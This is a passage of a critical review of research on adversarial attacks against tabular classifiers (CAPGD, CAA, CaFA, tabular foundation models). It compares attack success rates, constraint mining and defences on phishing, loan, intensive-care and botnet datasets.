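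CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget. The random start can help if the search from the original row gets stuck among infeasible rows.

CAPGD also returns the row with the highest L′ instead of the last one. This usually helps, but it can discard a success. For example, a feasible, misclassified row with a loss of 0.8 has an L′ of 0.8. If a later row has a loss of 3 and a penalty of 1, its L′ is 2, so CAPGD would keep the later row even though it is infeasible. Saving every feasible success separately would avoid this.

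### How the gradient attacks compare

Simonetto and colleagues used four datasets with hand-written rules.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Relation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | detect phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | predict which Lending Club loans will default | 28 | 10 |
| WiDS | predict which intensive-care patients will die | 186 | 30 |
| CTU | detect botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |

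One URL rule is that a hostname cannot be longer than the whole address. The CTU dataset is the feature-engineered version from FENCE. WiDS is useful for testing an algorithm, but an attacker seems to have little reason to make a dying patient look healthy.

The models were the neural networks TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. RLN regularises each weight separately, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME first trains on rows without labels.

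The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the robust accuracy under three attacks, including LowProFool, which weights changes by feature importance. Accuracy is measured only on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or loans that later defaulted. An altered row that is infeasible counts as correctly classified.

| Dataset and model | No attack | LowProFool | C-PGD | CAPGD |
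|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Across all models and datasets, CAPGD found feasible adversarial examples for 6,597 rows where both C-PGD and LowProFool failed. C-PGD succeeded on 132 rows and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too.

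Simonetto and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the adaptive step size raised TabNet's robust accuracy on WiDS from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repair made a difference only on LCLD, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. Removing either starting point weakened the attack, but doing so also left it with one attempt instead of two.

They did not test C-PGD with larger steps and no other changes. Its first step is so small that step size alone might explain much of the gap.

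### Why CAPGD fails on botnet traffic

CAPGD produced no feasible successful attacks on CTU against any of the five models. Simonetto and colleagues reran it with only some of the rules to find out why.

A single rule involving 90 features stopped the attack completely. It requires two sums, each representing the total number of packets sent, to be equal. The repair cannot enforce this rule because the left side of the equation is a sum rather than a single feature, and a gradient step that changes many of the 90 features is unlikely to leave the sums exactly equal. Rewriting the rule so that one feature equals the total minus the rest would let the repair work, provided the attacker can change that feature and the result is a permitted value.

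Inequalities also hinder the attack when there are enough of them. CTU has 324 rules of the form a ≤ b, such as a minimum not exceeding a maximum. TabNet's robust accuracy was 95.3% with all 324 and no other rules, 84.5% with a random half of the 324, and 43.0% with a random tenth.

FENCE evaded a detector on almost every row of the same traffic data, which suggests that the rules do not make evasion impossible. But the models and distance budgets differed, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

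### Genetic search and the combined attack

MoEvA2 is the genetic search that Ben-Tov and colleagues compared with CWL0. Simonetto and colleagues run it with a population of about 200 altered versions of the row. In each generation, the search combines and mutates these to make 100 new ones, then selects which versions to keep using three measures that should all be low: the probability of the correct class, the distance from the original row and the total penalty for broken rules.

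| Candidate | Probability of correct class | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

A is better than C on every measure, so the search can discard C. Neither A nor B is better on all three, so the search tries to keep both. B breaks a rule, but one of its descendants might fool the model without breaking any. Keeping the measures separate also avoids having to weight the penalties against the loss.

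MoEvA2 needs much more computation than CAPGD. With the standard 100 generations, it evaluates about 10,000 altered rows for each original row, while CAPGD computes about 20 gradients. The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) therefore runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD failed. The table gives robust accuracies, with run times in seconds in brackets.

| Dataset and model | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
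|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9% (1) | 18.2% (75) | 8.9% (17) |
| LCLD, RLN | 0.2% (1) | 0.8% (50) | 0.0% (10) |
| LCLD, VIME | 2.6% (1) | 24.1% (49) | 2.4% (13) |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2% (5) | 13.9% (77) | 5.3% (25) |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% (4) | 40.8% (107) | 40.8% (116) |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% (7) | 0.0% (157) | 0.0% (182) |

CAPGD gets most of the successes on the first three datasets in a few seconds but none on CTU, so CAA, which runs both attacks, took 8–16% longer there than MoEvA2 alone. MoEvA2's genetic search may succeed on CTU because a mutation can leave all 90 features in the packet rule unchanged.

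Simonetto and colleagues also tested BF*, a graph search like the ones Kireev and colleagues use. It beat CAA in only one of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 percentage points. Against TabNet on WiDS, it was much less successful than CAA and took almost three hours, compared with 25 seconds.

CAA also works on tree ensembles, because MoEvA2 needs no gradients. It reduced XGBoost's robust accuracy from 68.3% to 9.1% on LCLD and from 97.3% to 76.3% on CTU. But when it attacked a random forest directly on LCLD, it missed many adversarial examples. The direct attack left robust accuracy at 22.3%, while examples made for the most effective of the five neural networks reduced it to 5.3%.

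### What a budget of 0.5 allows

Simonetto and colleagues measure effort by ℓ2 distance, which they consider suitable for both numbers and categories, and set the budget to 0.5. They don't say how they scale one-hot coordinates, and that scaling determines whether the attacks could change a category.

With ordinary zeros and ones, a category switch has a length of 1.41, nearly three times the budget. Standardisation increases this to at least 2.83, because a column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. To fit within the budget, the value that marks the active category would have to be about 0.35 or less instead of 1. Unless the code does something like this, the main CAA results come from attacks that changed only numeric features.

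Numerical features can change much more. After min–max scaling, the budget lets one feature move by half its range, or 25 features each move by a tenth of theirs. Both changes have the same ℓ2 distance, but the second would usually take an attacker far more work. The paper doesn't report how many features changed.

On some datasets, robust accuracy depended heavily on the budget ε. For STG on the URL data, raising ε from 0.5 to 1 reduced robust accuracy from 58.0% to 16.1%. On CTU, two of the five models, RLN and VIME, were much more sensitive to the length of the genetic search than to the budget. The table gives the robust accuracy of all five models under CAA.

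| CTU model | ε = 0.5, 100 generations | ε = 5, 100 generations | ε = 0.5, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 40.8% | 34.0% | 0.2% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 86.5% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RLN looked almost perfectly robust until a search ten times longer found a successful attack on every row, so it would be unwise to call TabTransformer and STG robust on the same evidence.

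More search does not always help, though. On LCLD, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when MoEvA2 ran for 1,000 generations. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that the search had discarded successful rows, because it can't keep every candidate that balances the three measures differently. A population ten times larger removed the problem but took 3.4 times as long.

A larger budget also sometimes made CAA weaker. For STG on LCLD, robust accuracy fell to 38.5% at ε = 1 but rose to 48.9% at ε = 5. The rise reflects the limits of the search, as it did for BIM in the earlier benchmark.

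### Attacks on adversarially trained models

Simonetto and colleagues then attacked models trained on PGD examples. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy before and after this training.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| URL, TabNet | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% |
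| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

Training seems to have worked well for TabTransformer on LCLD and hardly at all for VIME. The TabNet results are hard to interpret because the accuracies cover only one class. A model that predicts death for every patient scores 100% on the patients who died, with or without an attack. A model that never predicts a default scores 0% on the loans that defaulted, which is presumably what happened to TabNet on LCLD.

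The same doubt applies to training that also used synthetic rows from the CT-GAN generator. Five of the resulting models had a robust accuracy of exactly 100%. They may have assigned nearly every row to the class under test, and their accuracy on the other class would show whether they did.

Chernikova and Oprea trained their domain detector on feasible examples generated by FENCE. FENCE's success rate then fell from 98.3% of rows to 16.5%, while the detector's ability to rank malicious domains above harmless ones stayed about the same. That ranking covers both classes, so the improvement can't come from calling everything malicious. But they tested the new detector only against FENCE, the attack it had trained on.

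The *TabularBench* benchmark, which also uses CAA, makes it easier to compare such defences. It includes the same four datasets plus a malware dataset with 24,222 features. A study of a newer kind of model used its data and conventional models.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a huge number of synthetic tables. It then classifies rows in a new table by reading some labelled rows from that table, called the context, without updating its weights. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 rows. They used an ε of 0.5 and changed only the rows to be classified, not the context. Each cell gives the accuracy first without an attack, then under CAPGD, then under CAA. CAPGD needs gradients, so it cannot attack XGBoost.

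| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7%, 22.4%, 9.0% | 97.1%, 47.6%, 25.2% | 70.7%, 49.2%, 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6%, 18.5%, 10.2% | 96.7%, 82.9%, 20.2% | 75.5%, 38.2%, 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9%, –, 10.3% | 97.4%, –, 16.3% | 80.4%, –, 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0%, 56.1%, 52.6% | 93.3%, 71.5%, 56.9% | 77.6%, 64.2%, 63.6% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best conventional ones. STG was clearly more robust than the foundation models on all three datasets. But RLN, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME all had lower robust accuracy than either foundation model on LCLD, so the foundation models don't look unusually vulnerable.

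Testing with gradient attacks alone can make a model look much more robust than it is. On the URL data, TabICL's robust accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD alone but fell to 20.2% when the genetic search was added. On the same data, increasing the search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models, so even the CAA figures are probably too high.

An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Djilani and colleagues ran CAA against VIME on LCLD, then gave the altered rows to the foundation models. Robust accuracy was 9.9% for TabPFNv2 and 8.8% for TabICL, about the same as under a direct attack. An attacker can also use a foundation model as a stand-in for another target, and can set it up quickly because it needs no training on the new table. On WiDS, knowing a tenth of the target's context helped the attacker almost as much as knowing all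 of it.

Foundation models can also be defended without changing their weights. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels. On LCLD, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, and it worked better than updating the weights. They compare this with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG. But the ordinary STG scored only 66.0% on defaulted loans without any attack, so adversarial training must have made the model predict default more often, perhaps wrongly for more good borrowers.

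Work from 2026 has not repeated these tests with rules that link columns. Nassiri and colleagues, who also attacked TabICL, enforced no such rules. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under nine conditions and finds that TabPFN's average score is higher in every condition, by 0.014 to 0.046. Judging by their names, most of these conditions poison the training data or transform whole columns rather than search for the worst feasible change to a single row, so TabPFN's lead is compatible with its poor results under CAA.

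## From an altered row to a real object: mined rules and phishing pages

Even when an attack changes only two columns and stays within its budget, the altered row can describe a customer or web page that could not exist. FENCE and CAA exclude such rows only if an analyst has written the rules in advance. CaFA, the system that contains TabPGD, mines its rules from the training data and uses a constraint solver to repair altered rows that break them. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to build real phishing pages from altered rows, which tests whether the rows are possible more directly than any set of rules.

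### Denial constraints

A denial constraint is a list of conditions that must not all hold at once for a pair of rows. The bank data offers a simple example. It records how many times the bank had contacted each customer before the current campaign, and the outcome of the previous campaign for that customer. If the bank had never called someone, the outcome has to be "unknown". For two customers x and x′, a denial constraint that leads to this rule is

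not ( contacts(x) = contacts(x′) and outcome(x) ≠ outcome(x′) )

Taken literally, this constraint forbids two customers with the same number of earlier contacts from having different outcomes. That is too strict, because the bank may have called two people once each and sold a service to only one. FastADC, the program that mines the constraints, can still accept the constraint because it tolerates violations of up to 1%. This tolerance also stops a single mistyped record from ruling out a useful constraint.

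To check an altered row, CaFA puts it in the place of x and a training row in the place of x′. If the training row is a customer with no earlier contacts and an unknown outcome, the constraint becomes the intended rule, but if it is a customer who refused after one call, the constraint forbids anyone called once from having accepted. CaFA therefore looks for the training rows that fit each constraint best. It ranks the constraints by their length, their support in the data and how often rows violate them, then keeps the best 5,000. It keeps only one training row for each, partly because pairing 5,000 constraints with every training row in the bank data would give almost 200 million rules.

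### Soundness and completeness

Good rules should accept genuine rows and reject impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure this with completeness, the share of genuine test rows that satisfy every rule, and soundness, the share of deliberately corrupted rows that break at least one.

They corrupted the bank rows using four reference rules from earlier work. Under one rule, the outcome is unknown if the bank had never contacted the customer. Another makes this "if and only if". The other two require students to be single and no older than 35, and administrators to have a secondary education. They started from test rows that satisfied the mined rules and changed values at random to break one reference rule at a time. The table compares three sets of denial constraints with an older kind of rule named after computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

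| Rules for the bank data | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |
| Valiant's constraints | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The chosen set of rules has the best balance, but it still rejects about one in nine genuine customers and accepts a quarter of the corrupted rows. Completeness was 95.4% on phishing and 84.7% on Adult, so about 15% of Adult rows break the rules before any attack. Yadav and colleagues, who used CaFA to test kernel machines, say that CaFA ensures valid inputs, but these figures don't support so strong a claim.

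The soundness figure also depends on the reference rules, some of which exclude rows that are unusual but possible, such as a 36-year-old student or an administrator with a degree. Two of the four rules cover the same link between contacts and outcome, which gives that link extra weight in the average. Random corruption can also change a value greatly, while TabPGD moves ordered features by at most a thirtieth of their range. The mined rules may therefore catch fewer impossible rows from an attack than the 75.1% suggests.

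### Why Valiant's rules are so permissive

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) had already used Valiant's algorithm to mine rules for attacks. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any rule that a training row breaks. In this paper, each rule consists of one value per column, and a row satisfies the rule if it matches at least one of those values.

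Their network example shows how this form can miss a correct rule. In it, SSH connections always use TCP, NTP connections always use UDP, and DNS connections can use either. The rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP" fails because a DNS connection over UDP breaks it. Valid connections also break the other five possible rules, so no rule prevents an attacker from running SSH over UDP. The correct rule, "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP or DNS", needs two values for the service column.

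Sheatsley and colleagues chose the restricted form to give the attacker as much freedom as possible, so that any protection they found would be a cautious estimate. Allowing more values per column also makes mining take much more computation, and at the extreme the rules accept only exact copies of the training rows. Low soundness is therefore an expected result of their design, but it makes the rules a poor test of whether an altered row could exist.

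Numerical columns add another problem, because Valiant's algorithm needs discrete values. Ben-Tov and colleagues divided each continuous feature of the bank data into four bins, so the rules can't detect a change that stays within one bin.

### Repairing a row with a solver

CaFA first runs TabPGD, usually with the CWL0 extension to reduce the number of changed features, and then repairs the result. It writes the mined rules as a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas. Most features stay fixed at their altered values. CaFA lets Z3 change only the features whose current values satisfy the fewest rules, up to half of all features, and uses binary search to find the smallest number of features that allows a solution.

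Suppose the attack has changed a customer's previous outcome from "unknown" to "success", although the bank had never called that customer. The solver can restore "unknown", which may undo the change that fooled the model. Or it can raise the number of earlier contacts from zero to one, which keeps the change but alters another feature. Both repairs satisfy the rule, and the solver has no information about which one keeps the row misclassified.

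The table shows how the repair affected attacks that used TabPGD with CWL0 against the multilayer perceptrons. Each pair gives the figures before and after the repair. The number of changed features is an average over rows that both fooled the model and satisfied the rules.

| Dataset | Features changed | Fooled the model | Satisfied the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2.07 → 3.07 | 94.0% → 63.5% | 49.6% → 93.3% | 47.4% → 58.5% |
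| Bank | 2.90 → 4.07 | 78.1% → 44.7% | 16.2% → 66.4% | 16.0% → 27.3% |
| Adult | 2.32 → 3.19 | 87.5% → 65.2% | 20.8% → 61.7% | 20.4% → 32.4% |

The repair raised the feasible success rate on every dataset, but it changed about one more feature per row. It also undid many successful attacks. On the bank data, the share of rows that satisfied the rules rose by 50 percentage points, but the feasible success rate rose by only 11, because most of the newly valid rows no longer fooled the model.

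The additional successes may have required much more effort than the averages suggest. If the solver didn't change rows that already satisfied the rules, the successes it added must have required changing an average of about 7.4 features on phishing, 5.7 on bank and 4.7 on Adult. An attacker who can change only two or three features would gain little from them.

Some repairs also seem to have exceeded the limit on the size of changes. CaFA is supposed to keep the change to each ordered feature within 3.3% of that feature's range during the repair. But in successful, feasible attacks on the TabNet model for the phishing data, the largest change averaged 5% of the range after the repair, up from 1% before it.

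CWL0's advantage disappears once the solver is available. After the repair, TabPGD's feasible success rate on phishing was 67.0% without CWL0 and 58.5% with it. On the other two datasets, the rates were about the same. The advantage probably disappears because CWL0 removes changes the attack doesn't need, so undoing any of the remaining ones is more likely to restore the correct prediction. Leaving CWL0 out takes more effort, though. On phishing, TabPGD changed 5.52 features per row without it and 3.07 with it.

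Ben-Tov and colleagues gave two rival attacks the same rules as CaFA, and CaFA did better than both on all three datasets. C-PGD, which penalises broken rules during the search, had feasible success rates of 3.4% on phishing, 10.9% on bank and 25.4% on Adult. It used the same step size and budget as plain PGD, which may partly explain the low rates. MoEvA2, a genetic search, reached 43.5%, 8.8% and 20.5% on the same datasets.

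### Better rules make attacks harder

Ben-Tov and colleagues also varied the number of rules for the bank data. With the least accurate set, CaFA's feasible success rate was about 78%, the same as with no rules. With the chosen set of 5,000, it fell to about 30%. Their quality score, which combines soundness and completeness, rose from 13% to about 80% over the same range. The phishing data showed the same pattern.

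The true success rate could be higher or lower than 30%. The rules accept some impossible rows, which inflates the figure. They also reject some genuine customers, so the figure leaves out some successful rows that a real person could have submitted. Nobody has measured either error on the altered rows.

The second error also matters when the rules are used as a filter. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that a system could discard rows that break the rules. With the 5,000 denial constraints, the bank would discard nearly 12% of its genuine customers. Valiant's rules would discard fewer than 1%, but would let through more than nine in ten of the corrupted rows.

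Training a generative model to produce plausible rows would avoid the need for explicit rules, but the results can be worse. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite work in which up to 99% of the generated rows violated feasibility constraints.

### Do constraints protect a model?

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that domains with strict rules are naturally more robust. They attacked small neural networks on the phishing data and on NSL-KDD, a collection of network traffic. Up to 82% of the rows altered by PGD broke the mined rules. They then repaired the rows with a solver and counted any it could not repair as correctly classified. This raised the phishing model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%, apparently meaning percentage points. The solver could not repair about 40% of the phishing rows altered by PGD.

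They had first tried to enforce the rules at every step of the attack. This sometimes left the row stuck in a small valid region with no valid path to any other, so they moved the repair to the end.

Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They repeated the phishing experiment with Valiant's rules and found that a better attack succeeded much more often. The table gives their results and the two 60% figures they attribute to the 2021 paper. That paper presents its attack results mainly as graphs, so the 60% figures were presumably read from them.

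| Attack on phishing data, after repair | Satisfied Valiant's rules | Also fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 100% | 87.6% |
| TabPGD | 100% | 82.5% |
| Plain PGD, tuned settings | 100% | 67.1% |
| Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD, as reported | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Sheatsley and colleagues' CSP, as reported | 100% | 60.0% |
| Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD, rebuilt | 89.4% | 32.4% |

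The 87.6% and 60% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different setups. The 2021 phishing model had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, while CaFA's had five layers of 128. The studies also binned continuous features with different algorithms, so their rules differed. The earlier solver could change at most 20% of the features, or two out of ten, while CaFA's could change up to five. The rebuilt version of the earlier PGD attack succeeded only about half as often as the original, another sign that the setups differed.

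The comparison with plain PGD is more reliable because Ben-Tov and colleagues ran both attacks in the same study. TabPGD with CWL0 beat plain PGD by about 20 percentage points on phishing, so at least part of the robustness reported in 2021 was probably due to a weak attack.

But CaFA's own figures under Valiant's rules may be too high. On the bank data, TabPGD with CWL0 fooled the model on 78.1% of rows in the main experiment, where it had no rules to satisfy, and on 87.8% after a repair with Valiant's rules. A solver that has no information about the model should not improve the attack this much unless it also makes larger changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues list precise limits on the size of changes as an advantage of denial constraints over Valiant's rules, so this repair may have exceeded the usual limit.

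Plain PGD shows the opposite pattern on the bank data. The repair cut its feasible success rate from 54.3% to 26.9%, probably because the solver also enforces valid categories.

CaFA's results with denial constraints support part of the earlier conclusion. The 5,000 rules cut the attack's success by between a third and two-thirds, even with the solver's help. Stricter rules seem to protect much better against a good attack than loose ones, which give little protection. It is unknown how much of that protection would remain against a solver designed to also keep the row misclassified, which Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest building.

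### Eleven phishing pages

An altered row that satisfies the mined rules may still not correspond to a real object. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore collected 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive of reported phishing sites. Their detector, a multilayer perceptron, had detected all 11. They calculated each page's features, ran several attacks on the resulting rows, and tried to build a working page by hand to match each altered row. They recorded whether they could build the page and whether the detector missed it.

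The most successful versions of the attack produced working pages that evaded the detector in up to 6 of the 11 cases (about 55%). The altered pages looked the same as the originals. Plain PGD did much worse, partly because it produced impossible values, such as a fractional number of characters in an address. Keeping the changes small and few also made the pages easier for the researchers to build.

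TabPGD with CWL0 produced usable rows at least as often without the mined denial constraints as with them. The constraints captured coarse relations, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed finer ones between different kinds of links. For example, the shares of empty and external links cannot add up to more than 100%.

CaFA fails here partly because each condition in its mined constraints compares one feature across two rows, so no condition can add two features together. A training page with 60% empty links and 40% external ones could support a rule that no page may have both more than 60% empty links and more than 40% external ones. But this rule would accept a page with 90% empty links and 35% external ones, even though the two shares cannot total more than 100%. Many such rules together would approximate that limit but leave gaps, whereas an analyst could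 write the exact rule in one line.

Eleven pages are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, 6 successes out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%, and one more success or failure would move the result by nine percentage points. The comparison between attacks with and without mined rules is just as uncertain. The same researchers also designed the attack, built the pages and judged which rows could be built.

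The detector was also an easy target. It was one small network that used ten features of a page's address and HTML, and the attacker knew everything about it. A commercial filter may combine such a model with other checks, which Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge could make evasion harder. The dataset came without code for calculating the ten features, so the researchers wrote their own, which may not have matched the original exactly.

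Other detectors can respond differently. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) tests a newer detector on pages from SpacePhish, a framework that alters the HTML. Earlier work reported that these attacks reduced detection accuracy by up to 50%, but SpecularNet remained substantially more accurate. HTML changes have little effect on detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands' pages.

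The study also doesn't quantify the effort of altering each page, and its eleven pages are too few to show whether low-effort evasions rely on many features or on the same few. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) examines that question by assigning an explicit effort value to each feature edit, which it notes research on realistic attacks usually leaves out.

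### Whether the altered object still works

A phishing page that no longer steals passwords is useless to the attacker, even if it evades the detector and satisfies every rule. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping each feature within the range observed for its original class. A flood of malicious traffic, for example, had to keep a packet rate seen in other floods. This precaution is reasonable, but it checks each feature separately and does not involve running the attack.

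PDF malware allows a better test, because researchers can open an altered file in an isolated system and see whether it still does harm. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether training on altered feature rows protects a detector against altered files. They repeatedly altered feature rows to evade each detector, added those rows to its training data and retrained it. Then they attacked it with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files and checks that they remain malicious.

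Training on altered rows worked for detectors that used a file's content and metadata, but not for those that used its internal structure. The structural detectors record whether particular paths through a file's objects are present. An attacker can't change some of these features alone without breaking the malicious function, and Tong and colleagues call these conserved features. Once they stopped the simulated attack from changing conserved features, the training also worked for the structural detectors.

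Standard statistical methods failed to identify the conserved features, so Tong and colleagues developed a separate algorithm. This suggests a limit on what CaFA can learn from a table. Mined rules describe which values occur together, but the table doesn't record which changes would stop a phishing page or a malicious file from working.

Attacks on rows can still be useful when they don't exactly match real attacks. Tong and colleagues tested the retrained detectors against several other attacks on real files. Detectors trained on EvadeML's files were vulnerable to these attacks, but those trained on altered rows with conserved features held fixed remained robust. This was true even for attacks that changed the conserved features.
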